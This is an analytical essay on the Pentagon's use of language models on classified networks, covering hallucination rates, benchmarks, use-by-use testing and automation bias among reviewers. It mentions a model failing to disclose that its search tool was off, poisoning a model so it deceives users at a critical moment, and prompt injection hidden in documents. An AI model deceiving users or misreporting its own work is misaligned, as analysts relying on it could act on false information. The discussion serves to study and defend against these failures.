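Michael drew a distinction that the memorandum lacks. On the podcast All-In, host Jason Calacanis said that anybody who uses AI daily may run into a hallucination, and asked how confident Michael was that it would not make a mistake. Michael replied that he did not know when AI would become clearly better than people. "It's certainly not there," he said, and "you wouldn't want to take huge risk with that."

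He said the military's tolerance for AI mistakes depends on what is at risk. It can accept them when an AI-controlled laser fires at a drone and misses, because little is lost, but it needs to be much more cautious in a densely populated area. He said the Pentagon was developing procedures for each situation. Later in the interview, he added that no system posing a real risk to civilians was ready to launch, and that the military was still working on basic autonomy for drones and underwater vehicles.

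Michael's other low-risk example was Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, which would put some weapons in space. A Chinese hypersonic missile might leave defenders 90 seconds to act before it released its warhead among decoys. A person could not react in time or tell the warhead from the decoys by eye, but AI might. He called the risk low because the interception would take place in space, against something already attacking.

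This is the best of the Pentagon's answers. The Pentagon concedes that the technology is unreliable and bases its use on how much harm an error would do, as a safety engineer would at the start. Michael and Amodei hold similar views of what today's systems can do in weapons that act alone around civilians, but they disagree about who should put the limit on such weapons in writing.

The examples are less safe than he made them sound. He considered what happens when the laser misses, but it could also hit the wrong thing, such as a friendly helicopter returning to the base. His own story about the Kuwaiti aircraft involved this kind of mistake. In space, a system that mistook a harmless rocket launch for an attack could start a crisis. The location alone does not keep an error from doing serious harm, but the military could reduce these risks by clearing the airspace or limiting when the weapon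 may fire.

The bigger gap is that Michael's scale measures how freely a weapon may act, and the model that summarizes twenty reports has no weapon. It looks safe on that scale because an officer reads its work and makes the decision, yet it may rank near the top for the harm an error could do. A weapon that misses a drone wastes one shot, but a summary that wrongly says a building is empty could lead to the deaths of every family inside.

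Michael said that populated areas call for caution. That should apply to a summary about a populated area as much as to a drone flying over one, but he did not extend his reasoning to summaries in the interview. His answer therefore addresses the researchers' point for autonomous weapons but not for decision support, where the Pentagon was already using language models.

### Deliberate falsehoods and ordinary ones

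The word "hallucinate" came up again later in the podcast, this time in reference to sabotage, when Michael explained why he had come to distrust Anthropic as a supplier. He said a rogue developer might "poison the model" so that it failed or tricked its users at a critical moment. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, summarized the fear as someone training the model to "hallucinate purposefully".

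Poisoning means tampering with a model, for example by slipping corrupted material into its training, so that it misbehaves in ways its users do not expect. Michael was concerned because, although Claude ran in a government section of Amazon's cloud, Anthropic controlled the updates and could, he said, change the model. He later told an interviewer, in remarks quoted by Gizmodo, that the Pentagon was making sure no insider could corrupt the model.

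That is sabotage, which has little to do with the researchers' warning. A model is just as prone to hallucinations when its developer is loyal. Background checks and control over updates protect against a rogue employee, but they would not prevent the invented line about the empty building.

One of Michael's measures could help with both. He wanted several suppliers on the same terms so that the Pentagon would never depend on one, and he was curious whether their models would "diverge" or "converge". An analyst could ask two models the same question and look into any disagreement. This would catch some hallucinations, but not those that both models produce, and models trained on similar text are likely to share some mistakes. Michael presented the use of several suppliers as insurance against losing one, not as a check on accuracy.

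Hegseth's memorandum also overlooks false answers that nobody intends. He worried that a company's ideology would make a model untruthful, and Michael worried that a company's employee would. By June, Michael was urging companies to protect their models against exploitation (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*), which is again a concern about hostile people. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an error rate for the language models on its classified networks.

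## The case for deciding use by use

Some specialists accept commercial models on classified networks but want evidence about each use before the military relies on them for it. They take Michael's idea, that AI should have more freedom where its mistakes do less harm, and apply it to language models as well as weapons.

Lauren Kahn is the closest of them to the Pentagon. She told DefenseScoop that the May 2026 agreements with eight companies were "necessary and, frankly, inevitable" and "long overdue". But she said the models would have no real effect at scale until the Pentagon trained its staff to resist automation bias and understand where the systems fall short. She thinks access to several models helps because users who compare the answers learn that the systems don't all work the same way. She did not call for a separate test of each use.

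Congress may require some training. *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI*, from the advocacy group ARI, describes a House draft of the 2027 defense bill under which staff in critical purchasing jobs would have to demonstrate AI literacy, not just hold a course certificate. These provisions cover the people who buy AI, not the users Kahn was talking about.

Jordan Kane, a former adviser at the US watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, and Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, ask for much more. They agree with Hegseth that many of the old barriers had to go, but say the Pentagon removed them without building the testing, policy and training that language models need. A model that has never shown its accuracy against human analysts, they write, "has no business in a targeting cell".

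### Naming the system and the task

Wood, Robbins and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, say in their article *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that arguments about "military AI" often go wrong because the phrase covers so many different machines. A facial recognition program may confuse two people, and may do so more often in some ethnic groups. A program that translates intercepted radio calls may instead flag a harmless local expression as a threat. Because these programs fail in different ways, evidence against one is not evidence against the other.

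Maven, for example, relies mainly on computer vision, older and narrower software that recognizes objects in images, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. Maven added models such as Claude only recently. In a 2024 Army evaluation cited by Kane and Chaudhry, it identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Object-recognition scores don't measure how often Claude invents a sentence, so neither critics nor officials can use them to show whether Claude is safe.

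Wood and colleagues suggest that policymakers state how the system is designed, what it can do, which step of the work it performs, and what control people have over it. For the missile site, that might read: "a language model that summarizes written reports, used to describe the buildings near a proposed target, with an analyst checking each statement against its source." The Pentagon's phrase "lawful operational use" includes none of these details.

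Wood and colleagues describe one use that raises few concerns, though they endorse no particular use. GAMECHANGER, a Pentagon tool for searching the department's own policies, uses a language model mostly to find documents and much less to write text. The user then reads the real document, so the model has little opportunity to invent anything.

### Four uses ranked by risk

The risk of each use depends on how much harm an error would do if nobody noticed it and how easily somebody could notice it. The four uses below are ordered from least to most risky.

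| Use | Cost of an undetected error | How easily someone can check |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting paperwork | Usually embarrassment or extra work | Fairly easily, since the writer often knows the facts and has time |
| Summarizing intelligence | A false picture that others may act on | By rereading the reports, which is slow |
| Comparing courses of action | A failed mission or the loss of troops | Only in part, because nobody knows how the enemy will respond |
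| Nominating targets | The deaths of people who were not a lawful target | With difficulty, often only by observing the place again |

Paperwork ranks lowest, but some of it is sensitive. Wood and colleagues point out that a model may replace a legal term with a near-synonym that means something different in law. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that the Pentagon launched a pilot in October that uses AI to manage the classification of sensitive information. That is office work too, but a document marked at too low a level could expose a secret. Wood and colleagues call even mundane office use of language models highly risky, partly because an enemy could plant corrupted text in the models' training data. This seems too strong for talking points that an official reads through before using.

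The risk of a summary depends on what its reader does with it. Wood and colleagues note that a system for processing intelligence and a system for nominating targets can make the same mistakes, but only the significance of the output differs. The line about the empty building may do little harm in a weekly briefing, but in a target file it is as risky as the nomination itself.

A staff gives its commander several possible plans, called courses of action. Software can check parts of a plan against records. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from Kahn's research center, describes a hypothetical target that requires four missiles. Two available F-35s can carry two each, but the plan works only if both pilots are qualified to use that missile, and the squadron knows whether they are.

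Other parts of a plan can't be checked against a record. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, warn that no amount of data can entirely remove uncertainty about an enemy's next move. Comparing plans therefore ranks above summarizing reports, where the correct answer exists on paper. Some systems have also struggled with the parts that software should handle well. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, found that Donovan, a product for military planners, was poor at calculation and at reasoning about geography. Newer models are probably better at both.

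### Why one test is not enough

An image classifier sorts pictures into fixed categories, such as "tank" and "truck". Before the military fields it, engineers can test it on thousands of labeled pictures and count its mistakes. That count remains a fair guide to its performance in the field as long as nobody changes the program and the new pictures resemble those in the test. But Probasco and colleagues point out that a model trained to find flooded buildings in aerial images of Houston may do badly in Germany or Russia.

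With a language model, neither condition lasts for long. The user can give it a new task at any time, and success at one task is a poor guide to success at another. On one benchmark that Kane and Chaudhry cite, leading models hallucinated on 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. Suppliers also keep replacing the models. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters in September that the industry's leader changes every month, "maybe every week". A model that passed a test in May may therefore be out of use by August. A model can also behave differently after someone edits its standing instructions or connects it to new documents.

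Kane and Chaudhry call the old approach "test now, deploy forever" and consider it obsolete for these models. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) describes a related mistake, in which a program office declares an AI component ready because it works with the surrounding equipment, even though nobody has resolved the risks in the algorithm itself.

Security testing can create the same false comfort. It checks whether software would endanger its host network, so a model can pass and still invent facts. Authorization can take 12 to 18 months, by which time the approved version is often out of date, so Kane and Chaudhry propose granting provisional approval and monitoring the software continuously. Models would still need separate accuracy tests.

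### What a test for one task would involve

If the task were to describe the buildings near a proposed target using written reports, testers would first collect real or realistic sets of reports from the regions, languages and sources that analysts deal with. They would need to know the correct answer to each case before giving it to the model. In some cases, the reports should not identify who uses a building, so that the correct answer is "not stated". In others, a school should appear in only one line, to test whether the model omits it.

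Kane and Chaudhry also want testers to attack the model, for example with prompt injection, in which an enemy hides instructions for the model inside a document. Human analysts would take the same test as a baseline, and further experiments would measure how carefully people check the model's answers when working at wartime speed.

Testers should set the error limit in advance so that an office eager to use the model can't look at its score and then decide that it is good enough. A stricter limit requires more test cases. A model that makes a serious error in one case out of 100 has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 cases without one (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so a clean run of 300 is fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1 percent. Similar evidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean cases. Even at one error in 1,000, a force that relied on the model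 for 1,000 targets a day could expect about one serious error daily before anyone checked the output.

The testers would run the test again after each update. Three models, each updated every two months and used for four tasks, would need 72 rounds of testing a year. Much of the effort would go into building the first set of cases, and later rounds would take less work. The testers would still have to keep the cases secret and add new ones, because a model trained on the answers could score well without being any more reliable.

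The US Army War College has piloted a military test called MilBench, in which faculty gave commercial models the college's oral examination for students. No faculty member failed any of the models. This is good evidence that the models can discuss strategy at the level expected of senior officers. Measuring how often they would invent a detail about a missile site would need a separate test.

An analyst also can't tell from a good score which sentence is false. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that tools to detect AI failures automatically, or to warn operators when an output is more likely to be wrong, generally don't exist yet. They would give language models narrow jobs in which hallucination is easier to limit, such as preparing versions of documents that are safe to release to allies, and would keep testing the models throughout.

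The Pentagon is short of people to do all this. Hegseth cut the staff of its independent operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025, according to Kane and Chaudhry, and the office responsible for AI assurance has also lost staff. Congress authorized a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee in the 2026 defense act, but by August the Pentagon had missed all three deadlines. The Pentagon relies largely on the companies' own benchmarks. Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to pay for independent testing at universities and federally funded research centers, and to require reports on the results. They also want Hegseth to put one person with a budget in charge of staff, computing power, data and evaluation.

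### Training on classified data

MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon planned to have AI models trained on classified data after evaluating them on unclassified data. According to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*, the training would use copies of the companies' models in a secure data center approved for classified projects. It is not clear whether the training has begun.

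Engadget suggests that such models could give more accurate and detailed answers about situations that resemble secret past events. This is plausible, because a model trained on thousands of real intelligence reports should handle their abbreviations and formats better, and more of the material it processes in use would resemble its training data. But the model could still make up a claim that a building is empty, and might now word it like a real military report.

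Evaluating the models on unclassified data first is sensible, because it can eliminate weak ones before anyone exposes secrets to them. It can't replace a test on classified cases, since those are what the model will be used for. Later training also changes the model, so earlier scores no longer apply. Testers would need to set aside some classified cases that weren't in the training data.

### Objections from both sides

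Researchers who want stricter limits can object that uses don't stay separate. Probasco and colleagues warn that operators are likely to push a language model beyond the tasks its developers tested, especially when they can just type a new request. Some managers encourage this. One official told Vincent that staff must run work through AI at least once before bringing it into the office. That was on the unclassified GenAI.mil, but the same habit on a classified network would defeat a list of approved uses. A summary approved for background reading can also end up in a target file. Software could limit what users may ask and label text that a model wrote, but it could not stop an officer from retyping a sentence without the label.

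Cummings is still right that hallucinations are unpredictable, since tests can measure how often a model fails but not predict when it will. But militaries accept people and equipment with known failure rates, so her point supports a strict error limit more than a ban on every weapons-related use. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, worries that the rush to adopt AI will displace human expertise. Accuracy tests would not detect that loss, because a model could pass them all while analysts forgot how to do the work.

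The Pentagon could object that deciding use by use would cause delays. ChatGPT was already late in reaching GenAI.mil, missing the early July date that Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*. Accuracy tests for each task would make Hegseth's 30-day target even harder to meet. The US Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* draws a similar lesson from Ukraine, where Russia's forced improvisation proved more effective in battle than the West's trust in sophisticated algorithms and ethical frameworks. Michael could add that nobody can list every use in advance, which was his complaint about Anthropic's exceptions.

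These are good reasons not to test everything to the same standard. A clerk can start drafting memos with a new model on the day it arrives, while the targeting staff keep using the version that has already passed testing. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that testing speeds up adoption in the end, because operators avoid systems they don't trust. An emergency may justify an untested use, but the commander should know it is untested.

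The three views differ on four questions. The first is how often current models make things up when they do this kind of work, since a very low rate would weaken the case for keeping them out of targeting. The second is whether human reviewers catch the remaining errors, as officials assume and Khlaaf doubts. The third is whether AI errors have already contributed to deaths in the war with Iran or the existing safeguards have worked. The fourth is whether the companies, the Pentagon, Congress or governments acting together should set the limits.

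## How often current models make things up

Published hallucination rates for leading models run from about 1 percent to more than 20 percent. Most of the spread comes from differences between the tests, because a model's rate depends heavily on what people ask it and how readily it answers "I don't know".

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a statistical explanation. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. His birthday is in the autumn, but in three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

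Birthdays are hard for a model to learn because they follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling rules from millions of examples and apply them to a new word, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. It will probably reproduce a birthday that its training text mentions many times, but if the text mentions the birthday once or never, the model still produces something that looks like a date. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that has had only its basic training should hallucinate at least as often as the share of such facts that appear only once in the text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

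Their proof compares writing true statements with sorting statements into true and false. A language model assigns every statement a probability, so anyone can turn it into a sorter by counting a statement as true when its probability exceeds a cutoff. A model that rarely wrote falsehoods would also sort well. Where sorting is impossible, the writing has to go wrong too:

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

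V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of plausible false ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text, which is usually small at this stage. For birthdays that the text never mentions, sorting is no better than chance, so the sorting error rate is about one half. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. The bound is therefore close to 1, and nearly every such birthday the model gives will be false, as with blind guessing.

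A commercial model probably didn't learn from public text whether anyone uses the building north of a missile site, and it can't work this out from a general rule about buildings. The answer has to come from the documents the analyst supplies.

Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce hallucinations, and at this stage it could learn to say that it doesn't know. It often doesn't learn this, which Kalai and colleagues blame on the benchmarks on which companies compete. Most of these give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20 percent chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so developers who train models for high scores also train them to guess.

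A penalty for wrong answers changes the sum. Suppose the test's designers want an answer only when the model's confidence is above some threshold t. They can subtract t/(1−t) points for each wrong answer, and a guess with probability p of being right then earns, on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is zero when p equals t, so guessing helps only when p is above t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, and the 20 percent guess scores 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 on average, so abstaining is much better. A test for target files could set t at 0.99, so that each error would lose 99 points. Even a model that was 95 percent sure would then lose four points on average by answering.

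### Answering from memory

The newest models show the same conflict between answering and abstaining. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests them with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. The models answer from memory. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no deduction for declining to answer. This scoring corresponds to t = 0.5 in the terms above.

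Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score, 54. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and its Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46. Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right, at 68 percent. No OpenAI model is in the top three on any of the benchmark's main measures.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, and so it measures how often a model guesses when it should have declined. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4 percent, and Carbon comes next with 11 percent. An 11 percent rate does not mean that 11 percent of Carbon's answers are false. Working back from the published figures gives approximate results for Carbon and Fable 5.1:

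| Out of 100 questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 5 | 22 |
| Partly right or no answer | 37 | 10 |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 59 | 68 |
| Score if an error costs one point | 54 | 46 |
| Score if an error costs three points | about 45 | about 2 |

(The first column adds to 101 because of rounding.) Fable 5.1 scores higher under the scoring that most benchmarks use, but Carbon scores much higher when errors are penalized heavily. A full answer from Carbon would be false about 7 percent of the time, compared with about 24 percent for Fable 5.1. The questions are hard by design, so the rates would be lower in everyday use.

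Developers can make a model abstain more or less often. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document published with the model, reported that the model abstained less than Mythos 5 on factual questions without reference material. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. The newer model was therefore a worse choice for users who would rather get no answer than a wrong one.

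Military users may also push suppliers toward models that guess. A tool that declines to answer more than a third of hard questions is frustrating, and an office that picks its model by what users like could easily choose one that answers even when it doesn't know.

Kane and Chaudhry cite much worse rates, of 27 to 85 percent, from a benchmark called HalluLens. When asked about things that do not exist, models on the same benchmark invented answers up to 94 percent of the time. An analyst would be asking this kind of question if a translator had garbled the name of an enemy unit. But HalluLens dates from 2025 and tested models that are now several generations old, so its figures are a poor guide to the models on classified networks today.

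OpenAI tests for hallucinations using conversations in which users of its earlier models had reported a factual error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors in this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much less likely to repeat the error that the user had flagged. The improvement was largest when the model had to answer quickly with little reasoning. OpenAI warns that error rates in the test are far higher than in ordinary use, because a model had already made a mistake in each conversation. The results are therefore good evidence that Astra is more accurate than Sol, but little help in estimating how often Astra makes errors in ordinary use.

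### Answering from documents

Analysts mostly need a model to work from the reports it is given. VentureBeat, a technology news site, distinguishes "contextual factuality", which means keeping to the data supplied, from "world knowledge factuality", which means finding facts in memory or on the web. A model that scores well on one will not necessarily score well on the other.

A model given the source text doesn't have to recall facts that appeared only once in its training data, but it can still misread the text. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered two or three, even though the word was in the question and has only one D.

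Google's FACTS benchmark includes a test of grounding, in which the model must answer from a supplied document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's best model, was 69.0 percent accurate on that test, give or take about two points. The other 31 percent of answers were not necessarily made up, since an answer can also fail by not dealing properly with the request. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model with the right documents will be right nearly every time. Google has since replaced Gemini 3 with Gemini 4, so the figure is better as a baseline than as a description of current models.

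Looking things up helps models avoid false claims. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published results from three tests of long factual answers. The version that reasons before answering made false claims at a rate of roughly 1 to 4 percent without web access, and 1 percent or less with it.

These rates count claims, and a single answer contains several. According to OpenAI, 4.5 percent of the claims made by the same version of GPT-5 in real ChatGPT conversations with web access were incorrect. Its answers contained 7.2 correct claims on average, so there was about one false claim for every three answers. Most of the false claims were minor, and 4.8 percent of answers had a major error. A one-page intelligence summary may contain thirty claims, and one or two of them would be false at a 4.5 percent error rate.

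A model connected to documents can also make false statements about its own work. OpenAI gave its models tasks that would normally require a search, switched off the search tool, and counted how often the final answer failed to mention that search was unavailable. With both models set to reason as long as possible, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. For an analyst, this kind of error may be worse than a wrong date, because a sentence such as "no report mentions civilians" is very misleading if the model could not open the reports.

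Some newer benchmarks resemble intelligence work more closely. Artificial Analysis runs one in which models piece together long, fragmented medical records, and another made up of legal assignments. In the legal one, work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. The same rule is sensible for a target file, where accurate sentences do not make up for a false one about the building next door.

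### Getting the same question right every time

Most benchmarks test each question once or report an average, but an office that uses a model daily will ask it similar questions hundreds of times. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts came in groups of four closely related ones.

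On a single try, the top five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and related prompts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with just over 92 percent, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

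Some drop in accuracy is unavoidable when several answers must all be right. A model that is right 97 percent of the time will answer four independent questions correctly about 89 percent of the time (0.97^4 ≈ 0.885). The same calculation applies to a staff that asks a model four questions for each target.

The exam measures reliability in general, and hallucination is only part of that. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misperceiving images, and giving the model more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. This matters much more if the military asks a chatbot to count the trucks in a satellite photograph than if it asks for a summary of written reports.

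Inconsistent answers can help expose hallucinations. The three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave were a clear sign that it was guessing, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies that use such disagreements to detect hallucinations. An analyst could ask one model the same question five times, but, like comparing two models, this would miss a false answer that never changed.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

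The Air Force has tested AI on work much closer to combat, in a series of exercises called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes the second exercise, a two-week event in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025. Six teams from industry and one from the Air Force watched battle-management crews choose aircraft and weapons for a set of targets. The teams then built software to help with that choice, and crews using it competed against crews without it.

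The software produced ten courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while the crews working alone produced three in about 16 minutes. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that ran the exercise, gave these figures.

General Claude added that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In his example, the software matched a target with an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud, which can blind the sensor. He partly blamed the short preparation time and expected later versions to include such factors. He also said that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to check the plans.

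The software left the weather out of the infrared plan, which looked complete but would have failed. This was not a hallucination in the usual sense, because the software did not invent a weapon or a target. The War Zone calls the programs "microservices", small pieces of software that each do one job, and does not say whether any used a language model. The result therefore can't be counted as evidence about chatbots, though a chatbot that drafted plans could make the same mistake.

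General Claude did not say how many of the machine's ten plans or the crews' three were unusable, so nobody can tell which side did better. If four of the machine's plans were usable, it would have produced more usable plans than the crews, provided that somebody could pick out those four.

If an officer needs two minutes to check each plan, checking all ten takes 20 minutes, which is longer than the crews needed to write theirs. An officer who stops at the first sound plan will usually finish sooner. The eight-second figure doesn't include checking time, so the time saved depends on how quickly people can find the errors.

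### Whether hallucination can be eliminated

Khlaaf calls hallucination an inherent property of language models, and an earlier mathematical paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), appears to support her. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often statements are true, so that statements it rates at 70 percent are right about 70 percent of the time.

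The result is narrower than the title suggests because it covers only models straight after initial training, which generate text without a question to answer. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper on the same mathematics, points out that the framework does not account for whether a statement is true. It counts as a "fact" anything that the source of the training documents could contain. If that source is Wikipedia, a true statement missing from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, as would an accurate summary of a new intelligence report.

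A finished product can also decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be useless. Other theorists they cite have proved that, for broad classes of language, avoiding false statements conflicts with producing the full range of true ones. Developers can therefore lower the hallucination rate as far as they like if their customers will accept enough unanswered questions. Khlaaf is right that no known method produces a model that answers everything and is never wrong, but that doesn't mean every product must hallucinate at a dangerous rate.

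The rate has fallen quickly. When AA-Omniscience began in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored slightly above zero. Only four of 40 models had a positive score, and Gemini 3 Pro, which joined within days, led with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The top score is now 54, even though Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The gains don't seem to come from memorizing the published questions, because models do equally well on the private ones.

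Other tests also show improvement. In ChatGPT conversations, 4.5 percent of GPT-5's claims were false, compared with 12.7 percent for o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 55 percent fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions that required a web search, and 35 percent fewer on questions answered from memory. In June 2026 Anthropic described hallucination as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. But newer models aren't always more truthful, as Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Mythos 5.

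Whether models are improving fast enough depends on the job. The best ones are probably good enough already to draft memos. But suppose that when a model describes the buildings near a target, 5 percent of its answers are false, and the military wants fewer than one in 1,000. If the error rate halved every year, that would take nearly six years, and if it halved every six months, nearly three. The Pentagon is installing the models now, so the promise of improvement doesn't resolve the researchers' warning about the most dangerous jobs, though it does weaken the case for a permanent ban.

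### What public tests can't show about classified work

A model that leads public rankings may still do badly at a particular organization's work. The research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, some of its own staff's tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch's staff write in ordinary English about public subjects, whereas intelligence reports often contradict each other, rely on some sources who are lying, and are full of code names and abbreviations that seldom appear in public text.

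GPT-5 was most accurate when it could search the web, which a closed network doesn't allow. A model there would depend on whatever databases the military had connected to it. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon lacks a unified system for giving models access to its operational data, so a model may have less information to look up than GPT-5 had in the public test.

Public scores also apply only to the settings tested. Artificial Analysis lists the same Claude model separately for different amounts of reasoning, and longer reasoning takes more time and computing power. An office that chose a faster setting to keep up with a war could not rely on the score for the slowest setting.

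The percentages also don't separate harmless errors from deadly ones. A wrong construction date for the missile site and a false statement that the building next door is empty each count as one false claim. OpenAI partly addresses this by dividing errors into major and minor, but what counts as major in a ChatGPT conversation may have little to do with what matters in a strike.

Omissions are even harder to score. OpenAI's charts for GPT-5 include the number of correct claims in each answer, which would reveal whether a model avoided errors by saying almost nothing. But a summary with thirty correct claims would score well on that measure even if it left out the only report that mentioned a school.

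## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Even a very accurate model will produce some false statements, and the Pentagon relies mainly on people to catch them. Researchers know little about how well military personnel do this. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) call the evidence on how militaries interact with AI limited. Most of the relevant experiments used civilians, often solving puzzles. These experiments show how people tend to treat a machine's advice, but not what share of the errors in a target file an officer would catch.

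### Approving and verifying

An officer can approve a target in a second with a click, but to verify it, somebody has to compare each fact in the file with the report or image behind it, and sometimes look at the place again. An officer might think hard about whether a strike on the missile site is justified and still never check that the building next door is empty. When officials say that people make the final decisions, they are describing approval rather than verification. The analyst who was in the loop when a chatbot made a false claim about a Chinese ship's cargo missed the error.

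An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) imagines the person in the loop after 18 hours awake, under fire and with seconds to respond. It warns that this person's click may reassure the public but "may also become a ritual". It suggests that people can exercise judgment earlier, when a commander decides where a system may operate, what it may attack, how confident it must be and when it must abort. Setting these limits in advance makes sense for a weapon searching a defined area, but it does less about a false line in an intelligence summary, because the commander may rely on that summary when setting them.

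Some proposals in Washington aim to make human approval of targets more rigorous. In a June letter to Congress, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked that a human operator approve every target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill that would require commanders to verify an AI-generated target using a source other than AI.

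### Automation bias and its opposite

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias more exactly, as relying on an AI aid more than its reliability justifies. An analyst who accepts a reliable model's summary of routine news is therefore being sensible, not biased. The same trust becomes a bias when the model is less reliable than the analyst assumes, or when the matter is serious enough to need a check.

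Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as a file that lists an occupied building as empty. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a summary doesn't mention a school and the officer never asks about one.

People can also trust a machine too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003 too much trust contributed to two accidents in which Patriot air-defense missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn write that the Patriot's automated tracking and identification failed, and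 that the units' established practice favored the automated settings.

A reviewer who rejected everything the system produced would have avoided the Patriot deaths but might have repeated the Vincennes disaster. Reviewers have to tell correct output from incorrect output, so experiments need to measure both how often people reject incorrect output and how often they accept correct output.

### The Wharton experiments on "cognitive surrender"

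The most detailed recent evidence on chatbots comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), by Shaw and Nave of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total, in university laboratories and online. The participants were not a military sample.

The participants solved puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

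In the first experiment, 359 people tried seven puzzles. A third worked alone, and the others could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and, just as confidently, the tempting wrong answer to others. People working alone got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 percent right when it was accurate and 31.5 percent when it was wrong.

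The participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did and its answer was wrong, they followed it 80 percent of the time. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

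Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* brought the work to a military audience in March, but overstated it by saying that users rely on the AI's judgment even when they know it is wrong. Participants in the first experiment weren't told which answers were wrong, and they mostly failed to notice. Someone reviewing a target file is also more likely to miss an error than to accept one knowingly.

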